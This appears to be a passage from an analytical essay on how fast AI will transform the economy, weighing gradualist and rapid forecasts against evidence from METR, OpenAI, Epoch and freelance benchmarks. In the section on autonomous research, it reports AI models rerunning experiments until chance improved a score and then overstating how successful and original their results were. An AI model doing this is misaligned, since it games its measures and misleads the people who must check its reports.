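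Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In a small survey inside OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees. The six included the two top models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

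These results are compatible. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between two helpers, and a helper can be extremely useful even if someone else has to catch its mistakes. Epoch set a higher standard, closer to what a firm would require before leaving a position unfilled. AI in late 2026 therefore looks useful but still in need of supervision, which is enough for fast adoption.

AI's easy fit into existing workplaces may not be enough for fast transformation. The first electric motors also fitted in easily, and for that reason brought only modest gains. A law firm that gives every lawyer an AI assistant but keeps its hourly billing and committees may be repeating that stage. Unlike a motor, however, a capable enough AI could plan the reorganisation itself. That would remove some of the delay, although the firm's partners would still have to agree to the plan.

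### Effects that build up inside a few organisations

The third argument is that AI's effects may be *back-loaded*, meaning that most of them arrive late and close together. In the scenario that worries Cotra, companies use AI mainly for research on better AI and better chips. They sell enough to keep going, but do not build an excellent personal assistant, because that is hard now and would be much easier after a burst of progress. Most people see little change for a while, and then they encounter a system far stronger than ChatGPT prepared them for.

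The AI Futures Project names three groups whose adoption matters most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face the fewest obstacles. They are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, and little stops them from using a new model as soon as they have trained it. When the group refers to governments, it means politicians and their aides more than agencies. It had less evidence about military use, but it noted that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year sooner than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that change will be gradual, leave military AI out of their analysis.

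If Cotra is right, weak productivity figures do not show that change will be slow, because in her scenario they are expected in the years before the jump, just as the J-curve leads us to expect them while firms are still reorganising. Narayanan thought the scenario unlikely because he believes much of AI's learning has to happen through deployment. He also observed that AI companies had, perhaps reluctantly, put much more effort into products than they had hoped to.

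Recursive self-improvement drives the scenario. If the first generation of AI researchers takes 12 months to build the next, and each generation works 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the following steps take 8 months, then a little over 5, then about 3.5. The total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations there are. Real research would hit some limit, but AI could improve a great deal before then. If each generation is also 1.5 times as hard to build as the last, the two effects cancel and every step takes 12 months, so progress stays steady even though AI does the research. The scenario therefore requires AI to speed up research faster than improvements become harder to find.

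Both calculations involve continuous change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but expects a steep rise, comparing the curve to the face of Mount Everest.

Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if he found AI systems inside AI companies working at the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. His answer fits badly with his earlier prediction that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. But it does suggest that researchers should look for evidence inside those companies, which they were able to do in the autumn of 2026.

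### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

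The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

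Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The public was therefore seeing less progress than Anthropic's own staff, which is a small version of what Cotra feared. Cotra, who has since joined METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

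The effect may be smaller than it appears. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff told METR the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. The answers came from quick, informal polls, and making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

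Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a road map". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for that result.

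OpenAI instead measures the share of research tasks that its agents finish without help. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own summary with further figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

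| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

By October the typical OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, up from half of one in May. Yet the pace of improvement had changed much less. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, far short of the doubling at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and most of the growth in agent use was too recent to have affected many finished models, but progress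 clearly did not increase elevenfold as AI labour did.

One explanation is that researchers do many things besides writing code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher's output can at most double, because the other half takes as long as before. Similarly, in July 2026 METR researcher Thomas Kwa said he did not think an eightfold rise in the amount of code at Anthropic meant eight times as much research. He was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed. OpenAI also expects that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks they do worst will fill more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks, and that the supply of compute may matter more.

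The evidence from both companies supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, which is part of what Cotra asked for, but it does not show AI systems in charge. At Anthropic, the gains came mainly from AI that assists people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers there credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the latest models, though some who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) said they had developed ideas with an AI agent. One of them doubted that the human advantage in choosing ideas would last.

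### Research without a human in charge

Two studies tested whether AI could do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first, in which Epoch AI gave two models a problem that a recent paper had solved. Neither model had seen the paper, which introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (the chips used to train AI) and no internet access, and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

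OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous measure that ignores how much it slowed training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated how successful and original their results were. This is a problem for the speed of research as well as for honesty, because a person has to check everything such a system reports.

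Two newer models failed to match the paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Fable 5 also failed when the researchers gave it the full text. The models were therefore limited by their ability to carry out an idea properly, as well as their ability to come up with one.

The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested judgement more directly. It gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission to a leading conference. They scored the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

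The agent did all the engineering without help, and the directions it proposed were close to those the original researchers had taken. But it tested its ideas on small datasets, some of which it had made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time to spare and more than half of its model budget unspent. Automated reviewers had warned it about many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it usually added a caveat and carried on.

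Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, also have a public position on the issue. But a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Both this study and Epoch's main test used models that had been surpassed by December 2026, and Owen and Bye stress how fast scores on their task have been rising.

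All of this is consistent with METR's estimate, because an assistant with poor judgement can still double the speed of a research team that has good judgement, as a large staff of technicians could. But the calculation in which each step takes less time than the last requires more than such an assistant. Once AI has sped up everything except judgement, the pace depends on how many people can supply it, and the acceleration levels off. The rapid view therefore depends on AI acquiring research judgement within the next few years. The rise in OpenAI's success rates makes this plausible, but those rates mostly concern tasks that a person has already defined.

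### What self-improvement would leave in place

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems would remain even if self-improvement succeeded.

The evidence from 2026 makes the bottlenecks to building AI look weaker than they did before. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, although it was not confident and its understanding had changed several times during the investigation. But nothing that happened inside Anthropic or OpenAI changed the bottlenecks to deploying AI.

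The AI Futures Project argues that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This might work on rules that serve little purpose, but it works less well on rules that exist because evidence takes time to gather. An AI system might persuade a regulator to approve a drug after six months instead of six years, but patients would then be taking a drug whose long-term effects nobody had observed, unless AI also found another way to predict them.

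Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on whether AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and in 2025 they thought the AI community was nowhere close to it. Whether that is still true in late 2026 depends on the definition. Anthropic seems to have already achieved it in the loose sense, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But the failures that Epoch and Kirgis et al. recorded suggest that nobody has built a system that can design its successor with no human involvement, as the strict sense requires. The loose version is now real enough to lower confidence in a forecast that change will take decades, particularly for work done entirely on computers.

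People who expect rapid change concede the most about physical work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially if using it means building robots and refitting factories. It does not think these barriers are insurmountable, and it expects AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork.

How long this takes depends mainly on how fast robot production can grow. A manufacturer that makes 100,000 robots a year needs ten years to make a million, but if it doubles its output every year, it passes a million in the fourth year. AI could help design the robots and the plants that make them, but somebody still has to mine the metals, pour the concrete and pay for it all. However good the AI's advice was, a factory owner whose ten-year-old equipment still works would have to decide whether to replace it, as the owners of steam-powered mills did.

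## The case for fast change held back by bottlenecks

On the intermediate view, AI may become extremely capable within a few years, but its effects will arrive only as fast as the slowest unavoidable steps allow. Those steps might take months in software, but they could take decades when they involve rebuilding factories or watching patients age. People who hold this view can accept the 2026 evidence of acceleration inside AI companies and still expect hospitals and building sites to change much later.

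### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He asks what would happen once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after such a system arrives, so they have no fixed dates.

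Amodei thinks the effect of powerful AI would fall between two extremes. It wouldn't transform the world in days, because people would still have to build hardware and run experiments. But he thinks it would add more than a little, because he can name hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster. To judge how much it would add, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot hardly helps. Amodei proposes looking at the *marginal returns to intelligence* in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

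When intelligence is plentiful, other things become scarce. He lists five:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and an experiment often has to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
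- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many reliable transistors.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this list. Their argument about irreducible error in forecasting is close to Amodei's point about complexity. They disagree with him about how these limits will affect AI over time. Amodei expects the limits to constrain AI heavily at first, but he expects AI to then find ways around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments or designing instruments that collect the missing data. He thinks only some limits, such as physical laws, are absolute.

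### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of these are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast as now.

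He gives two main reasons for thinking that biology is short of talent. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR delay is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can slow biology. It is weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the long experiments that cleverness would not have shortened. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, calls his figures guesses.

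Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because running more projects at once can increase total progress without finishing any one project sooner. If a project takes four years however clever the team is, a thousand teams starting together will finish a thousand projects in the fourth year, but none before then. Amodei expects AI to supply the researchers for these teams. Somebody would still have to supply the laboratories, animals and funding, and laboratories and animals don't get cheaper just because copies of an AI system do.

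### The speed-up formula

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up one part of a project:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

Suppose AI makes 20% of a ten-year project instantaneous. The other 80% takes as long as before, so the project still takes eight years. If AI makes that 20% only ten times faster, the project takes 8.2 years, and speeding up that part further would save at most about ten weeks.

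| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Length of a ten-year project if that share becomes 10 times faster | Length if that share becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

To finish a single project ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time it takes. Few biology projects could be sped up that much while researchers still spend weeks waiting for cells to grow and months on animal experiments. Faster thinking alone therefore can't produce the tenfold speedup Amodei forecasts. Researchers would also have to run many projects at once or shorten the slow steps.

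### Redesigning the slow steps

The formula treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but people can sometimes change it. In the ten-year project, suppose the eight slow years consist of five years of experiments, two years of building equipment and one year of waiting for permits. AI chooses the experiments so well that the team needs only two-fifths as many, and it designs equipment that takes half as long to build. The experiments now take two years, the equipment one and the permits still one, so the project takes four years instead of eight.

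The wait for permits took up a tenth of the original project and takes up a quarter of the shortened one. As other steps shrink, the unchanged steps matter more, so people have more reason to reform them.

Redesign also takes time. If researchers need three years to show that the new way of choosing experiments is reliable, the first project to use it finishes after seven years, only one year sooner than it would have without the redesign. Every later project takes four years. Someone who judged the new method by its first few years would see almost no benefit. Amodei similarly distinguishes between how strict limits are in the short run and how strict they are over a longer period.

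Some people who expect faster change think Amodei still gives bottlenecks too much weight. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he describes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls a bottleneck permanent, but being unable to rule out a shortcut is a poor reason to expect one by a particular date.

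### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones calls the slow, essential tasks *weak links*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones is cautious even though he accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

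Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. Their model depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one cannot replace a missing other. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be this many times as large:

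(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, this reduces to 1/(1 − s), the same as the speed-up formula when part of a project becomes instantaneous. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider an AI that does half of all paid work, or a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At their preferred value for σ, 0.3, output rises by only 18%. At 1/2 it rises by 50%, and at 3/4 it more than triples. The small gain depends heavily on how poorly tasks substitute for one another.

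Most of the gains come when the last weak links disappear. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, but the remaining 5%, such as teaching kindergarten or caring for people with dementia, always needed people. With σ at 0.3, output would be about 3.6 times as high. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at those remaining tasks. If machines eventually took over every task, the model would no longer have this limit and growth would explode.

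Jones points out that AI can do harm before every bottleneck is cleared. A company needs nearly every task to go right before it gains much from AI, but a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one part of it. Serious damage could therefore come years before most of the benefits, which gives an economic reason for Cotra's distinction between the first large consequence of AI and the last job it takes over.

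The historical evidence supports both sides. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even if their existing machines had kept improving. The estimate falls to 57% with a lower value for σ, and it relies on measures of automation from ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the finding is roughly right, most of the gain from better AI will come from using it for tasks that people still do, and little will come from improving it at what it already does well. But the finding also means that businesses have been removing weak links for over 70 years.

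Some critics think AI will remove the remaining bottlenecks far sooner than economists expect. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's account sensible but expects automation to happen earlier than Jones considers.

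Another difficulty is that Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks. Farmers in the model can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor, but they can't stop tilling. Many real farmers now sow straight into unploughed ground. Similarly, factories with unit drive no longer had overhead shafts to maintain. A model with a fixed list of tasks can show how much a weak link holds back output, but it leaves out the gains from no longer needing that task.

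### From laboratories to firms

In 2024 Amodei wrote mostly about experiments, but by 2026 he was talking much more about how companies adopt AI. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called slow diffusion "definitely real" and said that adoption would take years in some places. He predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and explained that the range was wide because of slow adoption. He suspected that powerful AI would exist well before five years had passed. But he also wrote that such delays "merely buy us time". If established firms adopt AI slowly, he expects start-ups to help them or take their customers.

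On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February, he described two fast exponential curves, one for what AI can do and a later one for its spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which individual developers and start-ups adopt many months before large companies. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

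The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that people blame diffusion when a model can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is risky and new staff need months to learn their work. An AI system could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy a system that had already done the job well. If AI were as good as a human worker, he argued, companies should find it easier to take on than a person.

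Amodei agreed that AI had not reached that level but insisted that delay inside firms was a separate problem. The Claude Code example supports him. Start-ups and large companies have access to the same product, so a difference in when they adopt it reflects the companies more than the AI. But the difference is a matter of months, and programming is an easy case because developers can run the code to see whether it works. Patel's objection is stronger for jobs where AI is mediocre and doesn't improve with feedback. He still paid people to pick the best clips from his interviews, a task on which he rated models about seven out of ten.

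In September Amodei went further, telling a Salesforce conference that even if AI stopped improving, people would be using only 5% to 10% of the value it could provide, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026). The New Indian Express' *AI speeds ahead, while governments and businesses struggle to catch up* reports that he made a similar point, without a figure, at a summit in India in February. Yet El Español's *Cuando Marc encontró a Jensen… y a Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying he had not expected businesses to be able to move as fast as they were.

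Amodei's basic position has changed little since 2024, but he now puts more weight on delays inside firms, which he thinks will be short. His figure of 5% to 10% is a rough guess from someone who sells the technology. If it is about right, companies could get 10 to 20 times as much value from AI without a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same figure as evidence that adoption lags far behind capability. They disagree with Amodei about whether closing that gap will take five years or thirty.

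### Is a middle position consistent?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a middle position between their view and *AI 2027* may be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They suggest that readers who want a moderate position may find that theirs already is one, since their expectations for AI's effect on work are more aggressive than those of many economists.

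The belief that AI needs decades of practice in real workplaces to learn most jobs contradicts the belief that it will do every job better than people by 2028. Amodei avoids this contradiction by rejecting the first belief. He expects AI to become highly capable through training on a wide range of tasks, and thinks the outside world mainly slows what it can then accomplish.

Forecasters often separate the two questions as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three stages. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is too old to be a good guide to when AI will reach human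 level. The wording of such questions can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. AI researchers as a group apparently expect a long delay between machines becoming able to do a job and the economy using them for it.

One can also consistently accept that many limits lie outside AI and expect most of them to be overcome within a decade. Even if an AI system cannot remove such a limit by improving its own design, it can help in other ways, such as designing a better instrument, and people can remove the limit themselves.

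How long an outside limit lasts depends on why the step is slow. If researchers lack a good method, more intelligence can help find one. If a regulator or a firm's partners have to agree, AI can improve the proposal but can't make the decision. If the evidence takes a long time to appear, as with the long-term effects of a drug, progress depends on finding an earlier measurement that predicts the same result. Amodei's timetable is plausible in fields where most of the delay comes from missing methods, but much less so where it comes from waiting for agreement or evidence.

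Even if most limits are removed, the effects may not arrive within a decade, because the delay depends on how long the remaining steps take rather than how many there are. If a 20-year process has ten steps and one of them takes 12 years, the process would still take 12 years even if the other nine became instantaneous.

The charge of inconsistency is stronger when it concerns how people will behave. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reduces the gradual view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep humans in charge and not skip safety measures. Someone in the middle can reject the prediction and still expect people to make that choice. But as the post notes, the appeal of capable AI would influence the choice. The more a hospital or a government could gain by removing a safeguard,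 the harder it would be to keep. Someone in the middle who assumes extraordinary AI and unchanged caution therefore has to explain why people would stay cautious.

The case also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Otherwise its supporters could explain any delay by pointing to a bottleneck and any sudden change by saying that the bottleneck had gone. Amodei's forecast for biology is more testable because it gives a number of years, although the count begins only when powerful AI arrives, and in February 2026 he said that it clearly had not arrived. If biologists worked with such a system for ten years and made only 20 years' worth of progress, he would be wrong about how much the slow steps could be sped up.

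## Can AI learn real work without years of practice in the field?

The gradual view depends on the claim that AI has to learn much of its work on the job. If AI can learn most jobs in a data centre, developers can train it without waiting for customers to use it, and the remaining delays come from the time people need to trust AI and reorganise around it.

### Why practice might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the unwritten knowledge that every workplace relies on. An experienced paralegal knows which judge dislikes long filings and which client wants a phone call before bad news, and probably nobody has written this down. Models can lack even very simple knowledge of this kind. In an exchange with Cotra in *Asterisk*, Narayanan describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new model and letting it go first, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good, a typical answer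 was that he must be good at reading robot minds. The models had not learned that the game only works if both players move at once. Those models are long out of date, but people seldom write down such things because everyone who has played already knows them.

The second premise is that developers cannot simulate many tasks well. AlphaZero could teach itself chess because a computer can apply the rules exactly, tell who has won and start another game immediately. According to Second Thoughts, it became better than any human in history in three hours. No program can predict exactly how a judge will react to a legal filing, and the judge's actual response may take months.

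The third premise is that mistakes on real tasks cause harm. A law firm can't lose cases to train its software the way AlphaZero could lose any number of games, because lost cases harm clients.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that each round of practice can be only somewhat larger than the last, as happened with self-driving cars. A simple formula shows why:

tasks in a round = mistakes people will tolerate / error rate

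If a firm tolerates 100 mistakes per round of practice and the AI system gets one task in ten wrong, the first round can cover 1,000 tasks. If that practice halves the error rate, the second round can cover 2,000. The number of tasks per round can therefore grow only as fast as the error rate falls. An AI learning chess can make any number of mistakes, so this limit doesn't apply.

If each round takes six months and the first covers 1,000 tasks, the total time depends on how fast the rounds grow and how many examples the system needs.

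| Examples needed | Each round twice as large as the last | Each round ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 1 year |

None of these cases takes decades, but the slowest would take 28 years if results were so slow to appear that each round took two years. So the argument for a speed limit can be right about how AI learns but wrong about how long it takes. People who expect rapid change think AI will need fewer examples, can practise where mistakes do no harm, or can learn from work people have already done.

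### How few examples are enough?

*Data efficiency* means how few examples a system needs to learn a task. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It believes that forecasts of decade-long feedback loops assume, without justification, that AI will never match human data efficiency, or at least never exceed it.

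The comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because sixteen years of learning how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do came before the 20 hours of driving. But this only weakly supports the argument that the need for real-world practice will slow AI down, because an AI system could also do most of its learning before it starts the job.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They note that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. There may be no single breakthrough that makes AI learn efficiently at everything. If they are right, AI could need ten examples to learn a company's house style but a million to learn to negotiate on the company's behalf.

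Measuring data efficiency would help, but Cotra said in April 2025 that she had looked for a good test and had not found one. It is hard to confirm that a model is learning something it didn't already know. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language that was absent from its training data. Cotra knew of such an experiment but found it unsatisfying because the model did not have to become fluent. They agreed that human-level fluency would be much more convincing.

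### Practising where mistakes are free

*Transfer* means using skill gained in one setting, such as a simulation, in another where practice is scarce. Cotra thinks AI companies are relying on it. They train models by trial and error on games, code and other tasks that a computer can score, and hope the skill carries over. As an illustration, she suggested that 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the real examples a model needs to learn the work of a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer from 10 million to 10,000.

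Her figures are guesses, but a reduction of that size would make the examples much easier to collect. If a firm has 100 lawyers and each finishes 200 pieces of work a year that are checked by a colleague, the firm produces 20,000 examples a year and could supply 10,000 in six months. To collect 10 million in a year, a developer would need 500 such firms to pool their clients' confidential files.

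Narayanan accepted that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count heavily against his thesis. Second Thoughts mentions one way transfer might happen. A system learning to write code at a superhuman level might develop general skills, such as planning, that help it learn other work with little feedback.

A test of AI agents on Apple computers gives a reason to doubt that AI can learn real work without years of practice. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of them with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It solved 73.7% at the first attempt when it ran inside OpenClaw, software that gives a model extra tools and a library of ready-made recipes for common chores. The improvement came mainly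 from the recipes. On tasks that matched a recipe, OpenClaw with Claude succeeded 89.4% of the time, against 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without one, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it.

Much of the agent's apparent skill therefore came from people who had worked out each chore in advance. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that general methods have not removed the need to build products. They note that social media companies run recommendation systems on increasingly general models but still surround them with perhaps a million lines of ordinary code. But a recipe for managing reminders is quick to write, and a more capable model might write its own after doing the chore once. The result shows that transfer was incomplete in a model that several newer models have since overtaken, not that filling the gaps takes years.

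### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Much better evidence for transfer comes from paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do it and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours.

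An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and problems such as corrupted or empty files in 17.6%. One typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

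Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from about six projects to nearly a hundred took place in a period long enough for only two of the six-month rounds in the table above. Such a rise would be very hard to explain if AI had to learn architecture or animation through a slow series of field trials.

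It is less clear how the models acquired the skill. Cotra pointed out in 2025 that outsiders cannot measure transfer properly without knowing what a company trained its model on. If Anthropic bought large amounts of professional work to train Fable 5.2, some of the gain came from real examples rather than from games or code. Even so, the company would have got those examples without waiting for architects to adopt its product.

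The index also leaves out much of what Narayanan and Kapoor think is hard to learn. A bad submission harms no one. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, so an agent never needs to know something that only the client's staff know. They also left out work that involves dealing with a client or belonging to a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

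These omissions matter for a test that Narayanan himself proposed. He told Cotra that the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Fable 5.2 probably meets this standard for some well-specified projects. A wedding or a lawsuit is harder because it starts with a client who may not know what to ask for. The learning argument now looks weak for work that fits in a written brief, but much stronger when a large part of the job is finding out what the client needs.

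Researchers have begun to test AI on long, messy tasks. In April 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter introduced CRUX, a project for these "open-world" evaluations. The study by Kirgis and colleagues was similar, and its agents did the engineering but lacked research judgement. Such tests are closer to real jobs than the Remote Labor Index is, but they are slow to run and grade.

### Learning from other people's work

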